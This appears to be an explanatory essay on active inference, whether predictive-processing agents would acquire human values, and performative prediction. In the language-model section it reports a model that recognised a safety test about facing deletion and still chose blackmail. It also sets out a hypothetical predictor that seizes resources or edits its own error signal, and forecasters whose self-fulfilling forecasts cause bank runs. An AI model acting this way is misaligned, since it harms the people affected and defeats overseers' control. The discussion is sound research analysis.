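The last term is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest risk is the one with the highest expected utility plus *b* times entropy. An agent that minimises risk is therefore very close to a goal-directed agent, but it also receives a bonus for keeping outcomes varied. No utility function over single outcomes could supply this bonus, because variety is a property of the whole distribution. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) uses the same correspondence to equate seeking preferred observations with maximising expected utility.

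Any prior preference can also be converted back into a utility, *b* × ln *p*(*o*) plus a constant, but the preference does not determine *b*. For example, a preference of 70% for one outcome and 30% for another gives a utility gap of *b* × ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85*b*, which could be small or large depending on *b*. To set *b*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, suggest asking the people affected how desirable the best and worst outcomes are. If utilities run from 0 to 10 and people call the best outcome 100 times as desirable as the worst, *b* is 10/ln 100, or 2.17.

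As *b* shrinks, the bonus for variety disappears. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that in this limit the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one that keeps its future states most varied. When it cannot observe those states directly, it subtracts a penalty for ambiguity from each plan's variety.

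Their proof ranks fixed sequences of actions, and a fixed sequence is often not the best plan. Suppose a train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2 with equal probability, and a board in the hall shows which. The fixed plan "read the board, then go to platform 1" catches the train half the time, and so does walking straight to platform 1. The board seems to add no reward, because neither plan lets the traveller act on what it shows. Da Costa and colleagues find that the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the action that maximises reward only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive version, sophisticated inference, lets later actions depend on earlier results. It can reach the maximum reward over any finite number of steps, provided the agent knows how its actions affect the world and infers its current state exactly.

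### Matching a distribution or maximising a utility

The bonus for variety affects behaviour only if the agent can control how variable the outcomes are. Where it can't, matching a target distribution reduces to minimising surprise, as *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) points out.

Suppose a café's music player can control which kind of music it plays. It has one button for jazz, one for folk, and a shuffle button that plays jazz 70% of the time and folk otherwise. The player's prior preference is 70% jazz and 30% folk.

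| Button | Expected surprise, −E*q*[ln *p*] | Entropy, H(*q*) | Risk, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Folk | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Shuffle | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

A player that minimises the risk presses shuffle, which reproduces the 70/30 split exactly. A player that maximises the expected value of ln *p* minimises the second column, so it always plays jazz and stays 0.357 nats from the preference.

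Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, call the maximiser's objective an evidence objective and the matcher's a divergence objective. They gave each a target distribution with two peaks. The evidence objective put its whole forecast into a narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost perfectly. (Millidge has also used the equivalence between preferences and utilities in reply to the philosopher William Ratoff, on whether error-minimising agents would come to share human values.)

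The difference may help to explain why, when one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They win 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, when they could win 90% by always choosing the better option. Millidge and colleagues show that minimising a divergence produces this pattern, and suggest that the extra exploration may be worthwhile in environments that change. But this explanation depends on people wanting their choices to be split 90/10. Someone who only wanted to win would have a preference over winning and losing, and would always choose the better option.

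The 70/30 match also depends on whether the player has a shuffle button and how it chooses actions. Without a shuffle button, it has to randomise its own choices. Da Costa and colleagues describe a standard rule that takes the most probable action, which would be jazz every time. They also mention drawing the action at random, which active inference does with probabilities proportional to exp(−*G*). Jazz then gets exp(−0.357), or 70%, and folk gets exp(−1.204), or 30%.

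The result also depends on how the designer describes the states of the world. The table assumes that the genre is part of the state and that the player observes it perfectly, so the ambiguity is zero. If the designer's model instead has a single state called "shuffle is on", from which the genre follows at random, the shuffle button has an ambiguity of 0.611 nats. Its total score rises from 0 to 0.611, and the player presses jazz instead. The derivation by Walters and colleagues explains why. Adding risk and ambiguity cancels part of the entropy, so the agent gets credit only for variety that gives it information about the state of the world.

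### When matching is safer

Matching limits the damage from a mistake in the utilities. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 outcomes. Ninety-nine are harmless and have a utility of 1. The other is harmful, but the designer has mistakenly given it a utility of 2. A maximiser produces the harmful outcome every time. A matching agent with *b* = 1 produces it with probability e² / (e² + 99e), which is about 2.7%.

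If the designer correctly gives the harmful outcome a utility of −3, the maximiser does better, because it never produces that outcome. The matching agent produces it about once in 5,400 choices, although it could avoid it altogether. At one choice a minute, that is roughly once every four days. Halving *b* reduces the rate to about once in 295,000 choices but raises the agent's exposure to the earlier mistake from 2.7% to 6.9%.

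Setting the preference for the harmful outcome to exactly zero makes the risk infinite for any plan with even a tiny chance of that outcome. If every available plan carries some chance of it, they all have the same infinite score, and the agent cannot tell a reckless plan from a careful one.

Whether matching suits people also depends on what the percentages represent. In the café, 70/30 may be the mixture that the customers want. But if a waiter is 70% sure that a guest eats meat, the percentage describes his uncertainty about one person with a settled diet. If he serves meat with 70% probability and a vegetarian meal otherwise, he has a 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% chance of bringing the wrong meal. Always bringing meat would reduce this to 30%, and asking the guest would be better still. Similarly, if a designer copies the percentages from a record of past behaviour, the agent will reproduce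 the mistakes in the record at their usual rate.

Walters and colleagues suggest a related score, the free energy of the future, for safety-critical uses. It counts expected information against a plan, so an agent using it prefers futures with little uncertainty. This could suit a vehicle that should behave predictably. But if the observations were Ada's evenings, the same penalty would give her assistant a reason to make her life more predictable.

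### An error that does not contain the goal

Some reinforcement-learning systems reduce a prediction error and pursue a goal in two separate components. In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates *V*(*s*), the total future reward to expect from state *s*. The estimate discounts later rewards by a factor *g* for each step of delay. After each step, the system computes a reward prediction error, the same quantity that Gershman's proposal adds up over time:

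δ = *r* + *gV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward and *s*′ is the new state. Training adjusts the critic to bring this error towards zero. It also makes the actor more likely to choose actions that produce a positive error, which tends to raise the return (the total discounted reward).

Suppose the actor keeps pulling a lever that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and *g* is 0.9. The return is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Once the critic has learned this, its error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. A second lever gives a reward of 5 at every step, for a return of 50. If the actor never tries it, the error stays at zero and the reward stays low. If the actor does try it, the error is 5 + 9 − 10 = 4, and the actor becomes more likely to pull it again. As the actor switches levers, the critic's estimate rises to 50 and the error returns to zero. A designer watching only the critic's error could not tell which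 lever the actor had settled on.

If the second lever gave a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, an actor that tried to keep the error small would stay with the lever that gives 1. The second lever's return would still be 50 on average, but every pull would produce an error of 5 in one direction or the other, however well the critic had learned. In the ordinary design, the actor doesn't stay with the first lever, because its goal comes from the reward, which neither the actor nor the critic can revise. The prior preference has the same role in active inference.

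### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how the form of the prior preference affects what an agent does. Their agents start in the top left square of a 3 × 3 grid and have to reach the bottom right square in four moves. They can see which square they are in but must learn what their actions do. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 plans. Only the 6 plans with two moves down and two to the right, in any order, succeed.

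The researchers varied the preference in two ways. A hard preference puts almost all its probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it out and gives more to squares near the goal. With goal shaping, the agent has a different preference for each step, and together these mark out a route. Without it, the agent has the same preference for the final square at every step. They trained 10 agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

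All 10 agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, shaped preferences learned more slowly, and some still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most later episodes.

Over the whole experiment, the unshaped agents reached the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures are probably shares of all time steps, in which case the maximum would be 20%, because an agent can be at the goal only in the last of an episode's five steps. With ten agents in each group, the difference is weak evidence that soft preferences work better.

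The shaped agents learned one route and kept to it. The others eventually found all six successful routes and learned more about what their actions do. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might help those agents if something blocked a path, but the researchers did not test it.

The agents without shaping also came to rate some failing plans as less risky than successful ones. This is because a forecast spread evenly over all the squares is closer to a preference concentrated on the goal than a forecast concentrated on the wrong square is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference gives the goal square 92% and each of the other eight squares 1%. An agent that has no idea where a plan leads gives every square a one-in-nine chance at each step, so the risk is 1.91 nats a step, or 7.62 over four steps. A plan that it knows will succeed passes through three other squares first,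 at 4.61 nats each, and has a total risk of 13.90, so the agent rates it as worse than the plan it doesn't understand.

In the experiment, other parts of the system limited the effect. The agents chose each move by adding up its support across all 256 plans, rather than by following the highest-rated plan. The six successful plans usually gave a move down or to the right enough support to be chosen. Hard preferences with shaping also removed the problem, because the preferred square at each step was the one that the correct plan would pass through.

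The failure could matter more outside a grid. Suppose a doctor's assistant has a fixed preference for the patient to be free of pain. One treatment is sure to hurt for three days and then work, while the effects of a second are unknown. Using the same arithmetic, the assistant would recommend the second treatment. The designer's goal would be sensible, but the way the risk term treats ignorance would lead to a bad choice.

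### Choosing the preferences

Prior preferences can represent nearly any goal. Any utilities on a finite set of outcomes can be converted into preferences, whether the highest utility is assigned to a patient's recovery or a successful fraud. Hafner and colleagues point out that divergence minimisation can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern of behaviour, by taking that pattern as the system's target. The description therefore doesn't distinguish a good assistant from one that has reduced Ada's life to a habit, because each could be matching its own target perfectly.

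*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) lets designers set preferences over only some variables. It gives the rest a risk of zero, which it interprets as the agent liking whatever it predicts. If a designer instead tried to make Ada's assistant neutral about her evenings by giving friends and painting 50% each, her own 60/40 split would have a risk of 0.02 nats, and the assistant would have a small incentive to push her towards an even split.

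Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a prior preference amounts to designing a reward function, and that minimising free energy does not by itself produce goal-directed behaviour. Walters and colleagues give a practical example. They simulated motorway traffic in which a "gatekeeper" computes how risky a vehicle's driving is and intervenes when the risk is too high, and they report that even a few gatekeepers made the traffic safer. In their framework, the people affected need only specify their preferences over outcomes. For the simulation, the researchers wrote these preferences themselves, as rewards for driving near a target speed and keeping a safe distance, and a penalty for collisions. They chose constants such as the target speed and the collision penalty by rule of thumb.

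A simulator can easily detect collisions. But if a designer wrote a prior preference for Ada to spend her evenings in ways she would endorse on reflection, the designer would still have to decide which observations should count as evidence that she was doing so.

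## Whether an agent that minimises prediction error would come to share human values

A designer who cannot write down the right prior preference for Ada's evenings might hope that an agent could learn it. An agent that learns everything else by predicting might learn human morals the same way. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that it would. Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, separately proposes that human values consist of prediction-error signals in the brain, where an AI system could read them.

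### Learning morals by predicting people

Ratoff points out that bad actors would ignore a policy of building only AI systems that share human values, so he wants a reason to expect good values in any generally intelligent system, whoever builds it. He argues that all such systems will have a predictive-processing architecture, perhaps because developers choose it, because it is the easiest to build, or because no other architecture can support general intelligence. He also argues that any system with this architecture will come to value people as ends and avoid harming them, whatever motivations it started with.

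In his 2022 reply, Beren Millidge reconstructs the argument that a predictive-processing agent would come to share human values. Such an agent learns and acts by minimising prediction error. Most of the human conduct it learns from has been decent, and very little of it involves taking over the world, so the agent will behave in much the same way.

This is surprising if desires do not depend on evidence. A miser who learns that most people give to charity does not usually start wanting to give. But Ratoff takes predictive processing to imply that desires and intentions are predictions. In later work he argues that, on this theory, an intention to act is a prediction that one will act, and a reason for acting is evidence that one will. An agent that at first predicted it would lie could then revise that prediction after seeing that people mostly tell the truth, and its intention would change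 too.

However, the agent would have to apply the evidence to itself. A burglar may predict when a family will leave for church without wanting to join them. One reader of Ratoff's abstract objected in an online discussion that an agent could understand human values without caring about them, unless its designers built in a tendency to adopt the values it infers. The reader thought the agent would also need a built-in tendency to look for needs and goals, or it might predict people the same way it predicts rocks and streams. Adding either tendency means making an assumption about the agent's motivation, which Ratoff's argument was meant to avoid.

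Colin Klein, a critic in the dark-room debate, has raised a further difficulty, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum illustrate with contaminated water in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. A thirsty woman's prediction that she will drink can move her to drink only if she maintains it, but she ought to give up that prediction when she learns that the water is contaminated. She could build exceptions into the prediction, but she would need one for practically every situation she might meet. A separate desire avoids this problem because she can stop wanting the water without changing her beliefs.

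Ratoff's agent faces the same difficulty. If the agent can revise the prediction "I do not deceive people", it can learn that prediction from human conduct, but a few successful deceptions would give it evidence to the contrary. If it cannot revise the prediction, the prediction will guide its actions, but the agent can no longer correct it. A designer could let the agent learn for a while and then stop it from revising some of its predictions, but would have to decide which ones and when.

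Junker and colleagues point out that predictive processing now comes in two versions. In one, the agent has only predictions, some of them optimistic and hard to revise. In the other, the agent plans by expected free energy and its preferred outcomes are separate from its beliefs, so it can believe it is in one state and prefer another. They argue that the second version explains more of human action, but only by reintroducing something very like desires. An agent of this second kind could predict people perfectly whatever its preferences were.

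### Choosing what the error compares

Millidge points out that an AI agent that minimises its error on a record of human actions is in effect making that record as probable as possible under its model. Millidge accepts that such an agent would probably be safe, because it would act like an average person. It might see a way to take over the world, but it would assign that a very low probability, since average people don't do it.

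He thinks that nobody would have much reason to build it. People want powerful AI systems to do things that people cannot do, and there are already plenty of average humans. Developers will therefore give their systems other targets. A predictive-processing architecture allows this because it specifies that the agent minimises errors, but not which two quantities the agent compares. If the agent compares predicted observations with actual ones, it imitates its data. If it compares the state of the world with a desired state, it can pursue any goal, since designers can convert any utility function into a prior preference.

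Ratoff intended the argument to establish an exception to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. Millidge replies that minimising sensory prediction error is one of the goals an intelligent system might have. Some robotics researchers already treat prosocial goals as separate from minimising prediction error. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes active inference as a robot's "software" and lists prosocial goals as another ingredient, along with training modelled on child development.

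It is also unclear whether a human-like upbringing would lead an AI system to share human values. In *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, a critic points out that children mostly play together because they have a drive to play, without any adult forcing them. An AI system without this drive would not have a human-like childhood, but if it has the drive, its designers have made an assumption about its motives as well as its surroundings. The reply is that play would be useful to a language model because it would help the model predict text. That could explain why a model learns how children play, but not why it would want to join in.

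### Bad records and new situations

Millidge concedes that the imitator would be safe, but its safety depends on having a fixed record to imitate. If the agent also acts to lower its error on future observations, it has the same incentive as Ada's assistant to make people more predictable. Millidge himself mentions the dark room as one of the strange ways such agents could fail.

Even with a fixed record, an imitator could do a lot of harm through rare actions. Suppose clerks in the record steal from one payment in 100,000. An imitator that matches this rate and handles a million payments a day would steal about ten times a day. An imitator that always took the most common action would never steal, but it would copy any bad behaviour that most people share. For example, if 60% of drivers in the record pass a stranded motorist without stopping, it would pass every stranded motorist.

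The record an agent learns from could also come from a group with bad norms. In *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, Colombo (2013) accepts that the learning process he proposes can lead people to follow "irrational" or even "immoral" norms. He suggests that evolution may have acted mainly on how people learn and decide, and less on what they learn. An agent that learned from the records of a corrupt office could therefore predict them very accurately and become corrupt itself.

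New situations are harder, because human records describe what people did with human abilities. No clerk has ever been able to read a whole city's letters in an afternoon, so we can learn little from the records about whether a clerk would do it if they could. If every till in the record also had a camera above it, the rules "people do not steal" and "people do not steal on camera" would have the same prediction error. An imitator could have learned either, and nobody could tell which until it worked at a till without a camera.

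Language models are evidence against the other half of Millidge's reply, that imitators would be useless. Developers first train these models to predict human writing, but a good predictor need not write like an average person. If a text begins as a careful proof, the most likely continuation is more careful mathematics. Even an imitation of an average clerk would be useful if a company could run a thousand copies of it overnight. However, developers then train language models on human judgements and on rewards for completing tasks, which fits Millidge's claim that useful systems will get other targets.

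### Language models as self-predictors

In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit describes the initial training of language models as a strange edge case of active inference. When a person moves her hand, what she sees changes immediately. A language model in initial training has no such fast loop between action and perception, because its predictions do not affect the text it receives next. An agent built from a language model has something like this loop when it runs a command and reads the result.

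A forum argument from 2026 goes further and treats language models as agents whose goals consist entirely of predictions, with no separate utility function. On this view, a model infers which world best fits the text it has seen, then writes whatever would come next in that world. Training and the software around the model make it more like an agent by giving its outputs consequences and making some scenarios much harder for it to simulate.

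The author defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action for someone who reliably grabs the glass when she believes she will. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. For the same person, "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it doesn't depend on her actions, and neither is "I will freeze", because she doesn't expect it.

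These definitions count some things as goals that people would not. For example, a man who expects to bite his nails throughout a meeting, and does, meets both conditions. The author admits that the definitions also leave out some obvious goals, because most Olympic medallists probably did not expect a medal when they started. The author suggests that such people have a strong bias towards the belief "I will win a medal", and that their beliefs about diet and exercise adjust to fit it. But if evidence cannot weaken the belief and everything else must adjust to it, the belief is working as a set point.

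According to the author, language models also learn to predict themselves. A chess player who notices that he has left a piece undefended may make his next move quickly and casually, because hesitating would alert his opponent. This requires him to think about what his opponent thinks of him. Training a model to satisfy users puts similar pressure on it to represent what users expect of it.

The main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that the company's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test scenario as artificial but behaved unethically anyway. The rate of unethical behaviour depended heavily on what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in, as classified by another language model. The author thinks Gemini may treat bad behaviour as expected in a puzzle or simulation, but avoid it when it suspects a trap. In one case, Gemini described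 the prompt as an obvious safety test about an AI system facing deletion, and still chose the misaligned option. The author argues that a utility maximiser would have a stable preference between blackmail and deletion, whatever kind of scenario it thought it was in.

This evidence does not rule out that Gemini is a utility maximiser. Someone who cares about real people may still shoot characters in a video game, because nobody gets hurt. If Gemini had a goal about the real world, it could also behave differently in a scene it believed to be fictional. Training that rewarded Gemini for solving puzzles could also make it behave differently when it mistook a scenario for a puzzle.

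The author also cites an experiment in which an AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the instructions about the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. This fits the theory well, since a model that acts on predictions about itself should act differently when its picture of itself changes. But developers also train models to follow instructions, so both kinds of instruction could affect behaviour even if the model's goals are not predictions.

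A better test would separate what a model expects from what would be worth doing. Suppose experimenters convinced a model that it had a 5% chance of succeeding at a task, where success earned 100 points and each attempt deducted 1. A goal-directed agent would still try, because the expected gain is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4 points. If the model's goals were just its expectations, it would be more likely to act out the expected failure. The theory would lose support if a model kept pursuing the same outcome after experimenters changed its expectations, its description of itself and the kind of story it was in.

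The author allows that a self-predictor with enough computing power might come to behave much like a utility maximiser, which makes the theory harder to refute. The bias that is supposed to explain long-term goals could also be used, after the fact, to explain persistence. The author acknowledges that the theory still lacks a full mathematical model.

Even if the theory is correct, it does not imply that language models will share human values. Human writing describes swindlers as well as nurses, and a model could predict that it is like either. The author therefore thinks that alignment depends as much on the identities developers help models form as on the goals they assign them. The author also worries that training models to deny having complex identities might teach them to hide their picture of themselves without losing it.

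### Whether software can value anything

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, raises a different objection to Ratoff's expectation that any intelligent system with the right architecture would acquire moral motivations. Kiefer argues that an agent simulated on an ordinary digital computer cannot have any true motivations, even if its program minimises free energy.

Kiefer reasons that small physical fluctuations in a living brain are part of how the animal forms beliefs and desires, so its mind cannot be separated from its body. Engineers, by contrast, design digital circuits so that such fluctuations do not change the result, which lets the same program run on many machines. Free-energy minimisation includes a tendency towards entropy, or variety. Kiefer thinks that only a system in which this tendency is physical can originate its own actions and change its basic drives,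 as people do when they change a habit or overcome a fear.

A simulated agent, by contrast, would have no reason to depart from the objective in its program. Kiefer therefore expects it to look for ways to exploit that objective. He imagines a powerful text predictor that can take its own earlier outputs into account. It could learn to seize resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict, or it could edit the part of memory that stores its error.

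Kiefer uses "deep alignment" to mean sharing the kind of motivational structure that makes it possible to value anything. He thinks genuine alignment requires this, but accepts that it does not guarantee agreement on particular values. On his account, even plankton are deeply aligned with humans. Agreement about politics or taste would also require similar cultures and histories of learning.

Kiefer's argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiment that compares the two kinds of hardware. He recognises that living things also exploit their rewards, as in addiction to drugs or to electrical stimulation of the brain. He regards addiction as a pathology that living agents can overcome, but it shows that physical noise does not prevent this exploitation. His text predictor would be dangerous whether or not it truly valued anything. In practical terms, Kiefer warns against trusting systems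 that only appear to have coherent motives.

### Reading values from the brain

To explain what human values are made of, Worley describes the brain as layers of control systems, each of which acts to minimise the error in predicting its own input. Experience changes some of these predictions, while evolution has fixed others. A system sends a positive signal when its error is low, a negative one when its error is high, and a neutral one when it has too little information. In this theory, the words "good" and "bad" describe how these signals feel as they travel up through the layers.

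On this account, desire is the feeling of noticing a high error and acting to lower it. Mixed feelings occur when some systems send positive signals and others send negative ones. Worley also uses the theory to explain why familiar things feel good, why losing them feels bad, and why unpredictable people can seem creepy.

Worley hopes that the theory would give AI systems a more direct way to learn values than watching behaviour, which requires an observer to infer a great deal about what is going on inside a person. If the theory is right, an AI system would mainly have to measure the activity of neurons, even in people who act irrationally. In support, he cites the theory's simplicity, his own experience of meditation, and Buddhist psychology, in which a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral feeling follows each contact with the senses. He says that the theory has a similar status to evolutionary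 psychology, with the same danger of inventing plausible stories, and that testing it would require better brain imaging.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that evolution probably made people like surprise, for the same reason that researchers build curiosity agents. Worley replied that one control system might monitor the bad signals from the others and create restlessness when there were too few. Demski doubted that such a system could have much effect. If eight systems each lose one point for every bit of surprise, the monitoring system has to gain more than eight points per bit before the person seeks surprise. He thinks human curiosity is closer to Schmidhuber's version, which rewards a fall in error over time.

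People can also look as though they are seeking predictability when they are not. A woman who has tried everything on a menu may order the same two dishes every week because she enjoys them. According to Demski, any agent that has learned its environment well will keep returning to states that suit it, whatever its values. Her orders are therefore weak evidence that she likes predictability for its own sake.

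Expecting something and wanting it also lead people to plan differently. A traveller who expects her train to be on time may book a connection that leaves ten minutes after it arrives. If she only wants it to be on time, she allows for a delay and books a later connection. Demski argued that a theory that treats desires as predictions must explain this difference. Worley suggested that people might notice expecting and wanting in different ways, but said he had no answer that satisfied him.

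Another commenter traced much of the disagreement to the word "prediction", because a "prediction" that someone never revises, and acts to make true, is an intention or a set point. Demski added that set points for scarce things such as sugar evolved because they helped animals reproduce, and that many animals get much less than their set points, which would therefore be very inaccurate as forecasts.

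Worley accepted the point about wording. He said that he had often used "prediction" to mean "set point", that he was happy to speak only of set points, and that he increasingly seemed to be describing ordinary control systems, which keep a quantity steady. This change makes the theory more plausible but removes most of its connection to prediction. An AI system would still have to find out what the set points are and what they refer to.

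They also disagreed about whether fixing a prediction is enough to produce a goal. Demski argued that predictive systems normally correct each prediction for the moment it concerns, so fixing one would produce a stubborn belief rather than a plan to make it true. Another commenter replied that predictions can cover longer periods. Someone who hears the start of "Happy Birthday" is already predicting the next 30 seconds, and an error at one moment can affect a prediction about the whole song. Worley answered that the brain as a whole does not aim to minimise error, and that its systems with fixed set points influence behaviour more than its systems that learn.

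An AI system that read the signals correctly would still not know how to improve them. A commenter on Worley's proposal gave the example of heroin, which produces strong positive signals. People want things to happen in the world, so the system would have to learn when a signal is a good guide to what they want. This would involve value judgements and probably behavioural evidence, both of which Worley hoped to reduce. He replied that people's objections to heroin are also computed in their brains, but a system that can change brain signals can change those objections too.

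In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues instead that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and associate with good or bad feelings. People come to act on these concepts through reward and by imitating socially approved behaviour. If this is right, a low-level error signal would reveal little about what Ada means by being a good friend. Millidge's account would also give Ratoff some support, because a language model could learn many of the same concepts from text, though it would still need something to make it act on them.

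### A person who expects to fail

Before his remarks on language models, Kulveit proposed a model of the human mind that combines active inference with conflict between its parts. In this model, evolution fixes some predictions, such as not being hungry, and the brain builds on them to form complex models of the world. Each fixed prediction, together with the machinery that serves it, can behave like a small agent. A person's behaviour depends on how these agents interact, so it may not fit any single utility function.

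Beliefs and motivations are hard to separate in this model. Kulveit gives the example of a person who strongly expects failure and suffering and may act in ways that bring them about because this reduces prediction error. Suppose a student thinks she has an 80% chance of failing an exam. Failing would produce 0.32 bits of surprise and passing 2.32, so an AI system that treated her predictions as her values would help her to fail. She may also have a fixed prediction of high social status that only passing would satisfy, but the error signals would not show which prediction she would endorse on reflection.

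Kulveit gives predictive processing a 95% chance of being right about perception, but active inference only a 60% chance of being a basic design principle of the brain. He gives Friston's explanation of where goals come from a 10% chance of being complete. The boldest claim he is willing to draw from active inference alone is that people are biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when they harm themselves by taking them.

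Demski believes that this bias exists but attributes it to the benefit that members of a social species can get from appearing to be right. He suggests testing non-social animals. In one possible test, an animal tries to raise its paw as high as possible while false feedback makes the paw seem lower than it is. When the feedback becomes accurate, an animal that minimised prediction error might lower its paw to restore the reading it expected. Demski notes that an animal without this motive might also lower its paw, because it has learned that it is doing better than it thought and decides that the extra effort is not worthwhile.

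If Kulveit is right about conflict within the mind, asking people what they want will not always settle what they value either. An AI system could get different answers from the student by asking about the exam the night before or about her career on a calm afternoon. By choosing its questions, the system could give one part of her mind more influence than another, and Kulveit warns that it would then have a lot of power to manipulate her.

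## Predictions that change the people they are about

If a school tells a student she has an 80% chance of failing an exam and she gives up revising, the forecast helps to cause the failure that later seems to confirm it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. In one of their examples, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges that she is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts likewise change which roads drivers take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol.

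Sometimes a forecast is meant to change what happens. A doctor who warns a patient about a high risk of illness hopes that the warning will prevent it. A forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, is too broad when it says that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. But a predictor needs very little power to have an effect. Ada's assistant had to manage her diary to make her evenings predictable, while a forecaster only needs an audience that believes the forecast.

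### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a 5% chance, most people leave their money where it is and the chance is 5%. If it announces 99%, people rush to withdraw and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once the newspaper has announced them, but their expected squared errors differ:

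5% forecast: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

99% forecast: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

A forecaster that minimises expected error therefore predicts the run. This cuts its error by almost four-fifths, but the depositors lose their bank. Both forecasts are honest, so requiring honesty would not settle which one it makes. It chooses the forecast that scores better under the scoring rule, which is the one whose outcome is closer to certain.

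*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a function *f* to describe how a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. If the forecaster announces the probability *p*, the real probability becomes *f*(*p*). A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. At least one fixed point exists if *f* has no sudden jumps. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon worked on public forecasts of this kind in the 1950s, and the 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* starts from their results.

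The forecast with the lowest error need not be a fixed point at all. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example of their own, in which

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The accurate announcements are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with two inaccurate ones.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
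| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An error-minimising forecaster would announce that a run is certain. This is false, and it also makes a run more likely than any of the accurate forecasts would. The reason is that expected squared error has two parts:

expected error = *f*(*p*) × (1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))²

The first part is how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second is how inaccurate the announcement is. Starting from 90%, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the second part, because the square of a small number is tiny. It reduces the first part by more, because it frightens some extra depositors. Ordinarily the forecaster cannot change the first part, so it does best by being honest.

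### Performative risk and retraining

Perdomo and colleagues extend this to machine-learning models. Suppose θ stands for a model's internal numbers, ℓ is its loss on a single case *Z*, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people respond to the model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training assumes that D is the same whatever the model predicts. When D depends on θ, a model can be best in two ways. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the cases it produces, so retraining it on those cases leaves it unchanged.

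"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast. If engineers start with a forecast of 50% and retrain after each round, the forecast moves to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. This stable forecast is accurate, because the chance of heads is then also 75%. The optimal forecast, which minimises expected squared error, is 83.3%, although the chance of heads is then only 76.7%. Its expected squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable forecast.

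Retraining settles in this way if the loss function is suitably curved, as squared error is, and the model's influence is weak enough. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. This guarantee weakens as the model's influence grows, and it would not help in the bank-run example.

When the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and only 20% die. A model retrained on that record predicts 20%, so the care stops and 90% die. No forecast is accurate for these patients. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected squared error, 0.13, but the unit then gives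 no extra care. A forecast of 90% would save most of them, but its expected error would be 0.65, five times as high.

A stable forecast can also be bad. In the second bank-run example, repeated retraining moves any forecast below 60% to 10% and any forecast above 60% to 90%. The newspaper has no incentive to cause a run, but if its first forecast happens to be 65%, retraining will still lead to one.

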